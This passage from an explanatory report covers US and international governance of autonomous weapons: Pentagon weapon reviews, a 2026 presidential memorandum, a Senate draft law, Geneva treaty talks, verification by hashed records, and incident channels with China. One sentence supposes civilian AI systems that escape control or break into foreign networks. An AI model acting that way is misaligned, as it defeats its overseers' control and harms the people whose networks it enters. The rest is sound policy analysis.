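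Besides mines, the directive excludes cyber operations and systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion seems to cover targeting software such as Maven, although that software can determine which targets an officer sees. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the officials apply the review. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to undergo it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found the department unwilling to discuss its reviews nine months after the revision.

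### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so some of the 2023 requirements may have changed.

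The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, and it replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon that a hasty revision could shorten testing and weaken human judgement over the use of force, according to his office.

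Gallego describes an indirect danger of buying software faster: shorter tests leave more faults for crews to discover in combat. Faster buying does not by itself give an officer less time to decide, and a better display could give him more. The new text could also close gaps. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 version does contain general requirements, such as proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.

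The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An officer might satisfy that definition by grounding a fleet of drones after one has hit the wrong house, but a stop command that works before impact is a much stronger safeguard. The memorandum also orders the government to ensure that no company can disable or alter, without federal approval, an AI system the armed forces depend on. This prevents a supplier from switching off software during a war, but it also means that only the military can stop a system that has gone wrong.

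### The Senate committee's draft law

A law would be harder to loosen than a directive, which a president can rewrite without asking Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft largely supports such weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

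The draft would require that human operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. Such records can correct human memory, as when recordings from the Vincennes showed that Flight 655 had been climbing.

The draft builds on two earlier bills, and the details of their wording matter. A bill text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) requires "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. The Office of Senator Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) calls for the ability to supervise and stop the use of force "when appropriate given system design". If a final law included Kelly's qualification, a manufacturer could argue that a drone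 designed to fly without a radio link needs no stop command.

Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the draft's rule on lethal force. The rule forbids such force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive uses the same phrase, and the Arms Control Association points out that the phrase has never been clearly defined. The committee tried to define it by listing supervision, termination and the other requirements.

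The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If one malfunction in 100 injures somebody, a service that studies only the malfunctions that cause injuries sees 1 per cent of the evidence. A repository works only if crews report mistakes that could damage their careers and someone has the staff to act on the reports. The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

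Another clause bans the use of AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would turn part of the existing promises of human control into law. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, which this clause does not do.

The draft does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own version on 22 July. On 14 July, a motion to open debate in the Senate had failed 50–46, short of the 60 votes it needed. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still treated the final act as pending in early October. The Pentagon memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained also treated legislation for the new drone command as uncertain.

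The bill lapses if Congress does not finish it by 3 January 2027. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, so senators who wrote much of this text would then be in the majority and could reintroduce it. The repository may have the best chance in either Congress because the House bill also contains a programme for reporting AI incidents.

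### Two more years in Geneva

American rules do not bind other countries, which is one reason many governments want a treaty. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow their experts' text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.

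The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. On the last night, diplomats weakened the proposal to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on 21 November, they were still proposing to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three they had dropped both phrases, reportedly because Russia objected to them. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding.

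Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls it a non-committal process in which either power can veto binding rules. Both descriptions fit the text. The experts have a task and a deadline, but the hardest question will come up again in 2028 under the same voting rule.

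Supporters of a treaty argue that armies are already using the technology and that civilians will suffer while diplomats wait. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict all others. It points to an October 2026 resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

The United States has argued for years that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that better sensors and software could spare civilians. In 2021 its delegation proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. Løvold reports a corridor rumor that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. His headline blames both governments, but most of the specific objections he describes are Russian.

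Existing law prohibits attacks on civilians whatever weapon is used, but it does not specify how long a drone may search or whether anyone must be able to recall it. An army can therefore legally use drones in ways that leave no time for a human decision.

The 163 states could negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the same convention had disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their sale and use in much of the world, but it would not directly limit the arsenals that matter most in a crisis between nuclear powers.

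### What a rival can check

Even a willing government would struggle to prove that it obeys a limit on software, because a drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

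Inspectors could ask to read the code, but the owner would refuse because the code would show an enemy how to deceive the weapon. If the weapon uses machine learning, its behaviour also depends on millions of numbers that nobody can read like a list of rules. An inspection also proves little about how the weapon will behave after a software update. Nuclear arms treaties were easier to verify because inspectors could count silos and bombers, and a government cannot build a new submarine quickly.

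Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For each attack, an army would store a sealed record that includes what the operator saw and did. It would then give an inspection body a hash, which is a short digital fingerprint computed from the record. If the army later altered a single character of the record, the hash would no longer match. The army could keep the record secret unless someone challenged the attack, and then use it to show that a person had approved the attack.

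A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the army handed over the hash, but not that the record was true to begin with or that the army recorded every attack. Hashes would help most when a government wants others to believe its account, for example after a malfunction.

Physical facts are easier to observe. Satellite images can show how many launchers there are and where, and foreign officers watching an exercise can see how many drones one operator controls. If a gun responds within half a second, no human approved that shot, but a slower response does not prove that a person was involved.

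Governments could therefore agree on how far from the border to keep armed drones, instead of agreeing on software. A drone that flies at 150 kilometres an hour from a base 50 kilometres behind the border needs 20 minutes to reach it. If both sides keep their armed drones that far back, each gains up to 20 minutes of warning whatever software the other uses, and satellites can check most of the bases. However, neither side's drones could then respond quickly to an attack at the border. Small drones hidden in lorries would also escape detection, as they did before Ukraine's raid on the Russian bombers.

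### An incidents agreement and a crisis channel

Rivals can also set rules for how their weapons behave when they encounter each other, behavior that each side can observe. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement that would create a forum for governments to share information about military systems that use machine learning. He thinks it could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

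His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks. Each navy promised to use agreed signals, to warn of dangerous exercises and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other's ships. Officers from both sides met yearly to discuss complaints. American officials reported fewer dangerous encounters afterwards, and the meetings continued through bad periods in the Cold War. But the agreement could not prevent deliberate harassment. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

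A version for autonomous systems would need different rules, because an uncrewed boat reacts only to signals its programmers foresaw, while a captain can understand an unusual signal and change course. Governments could agree on a minimum distance from crewed ships, a radio message that identifies a vessel as uncrewed, and a duty to report a lost drone within an hour. These rules would address collisions and malfunctions mistaken for deliberate acts, but they would do little about a weapon that works as its owner intended. A government could also still falsely report a deliberate flight as a loss.

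Prompt information can help even between hostile states. During the drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, Belarusian officers warned their Polish counterparts that drones were approaching, and Poland's chief of the general staff later said the warning was useful. By contrast, when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, it reportedly did not use the two countries' military hotline.

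In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Neither government has explained in detail which incidents the channel covers. It may be meant mainly for civilian systems that escape control or break into foreign networks, in which case the two governments would still use the older defence communication lines to deal with a stray military drone.

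China's record with those lines gives reason for doubt. It suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. American officials want such lines to prevent accidents, while Chinese officials have often treated them as a favour they can withdraw when relations are bad. A channel that both presidents have endorsed may be harder to ignore, and technicians who know each other from regular meetings could use it without waiting for a minister.

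The channel also has to be faster than the weapons. If two officials need ten minutes to reach each other, an exchange on the river with one-minute rounds will have grown to 16 times its original size before they speak. If A's guns must wait 14 minutes before returning fire, the officials can talk before A fires a shell.
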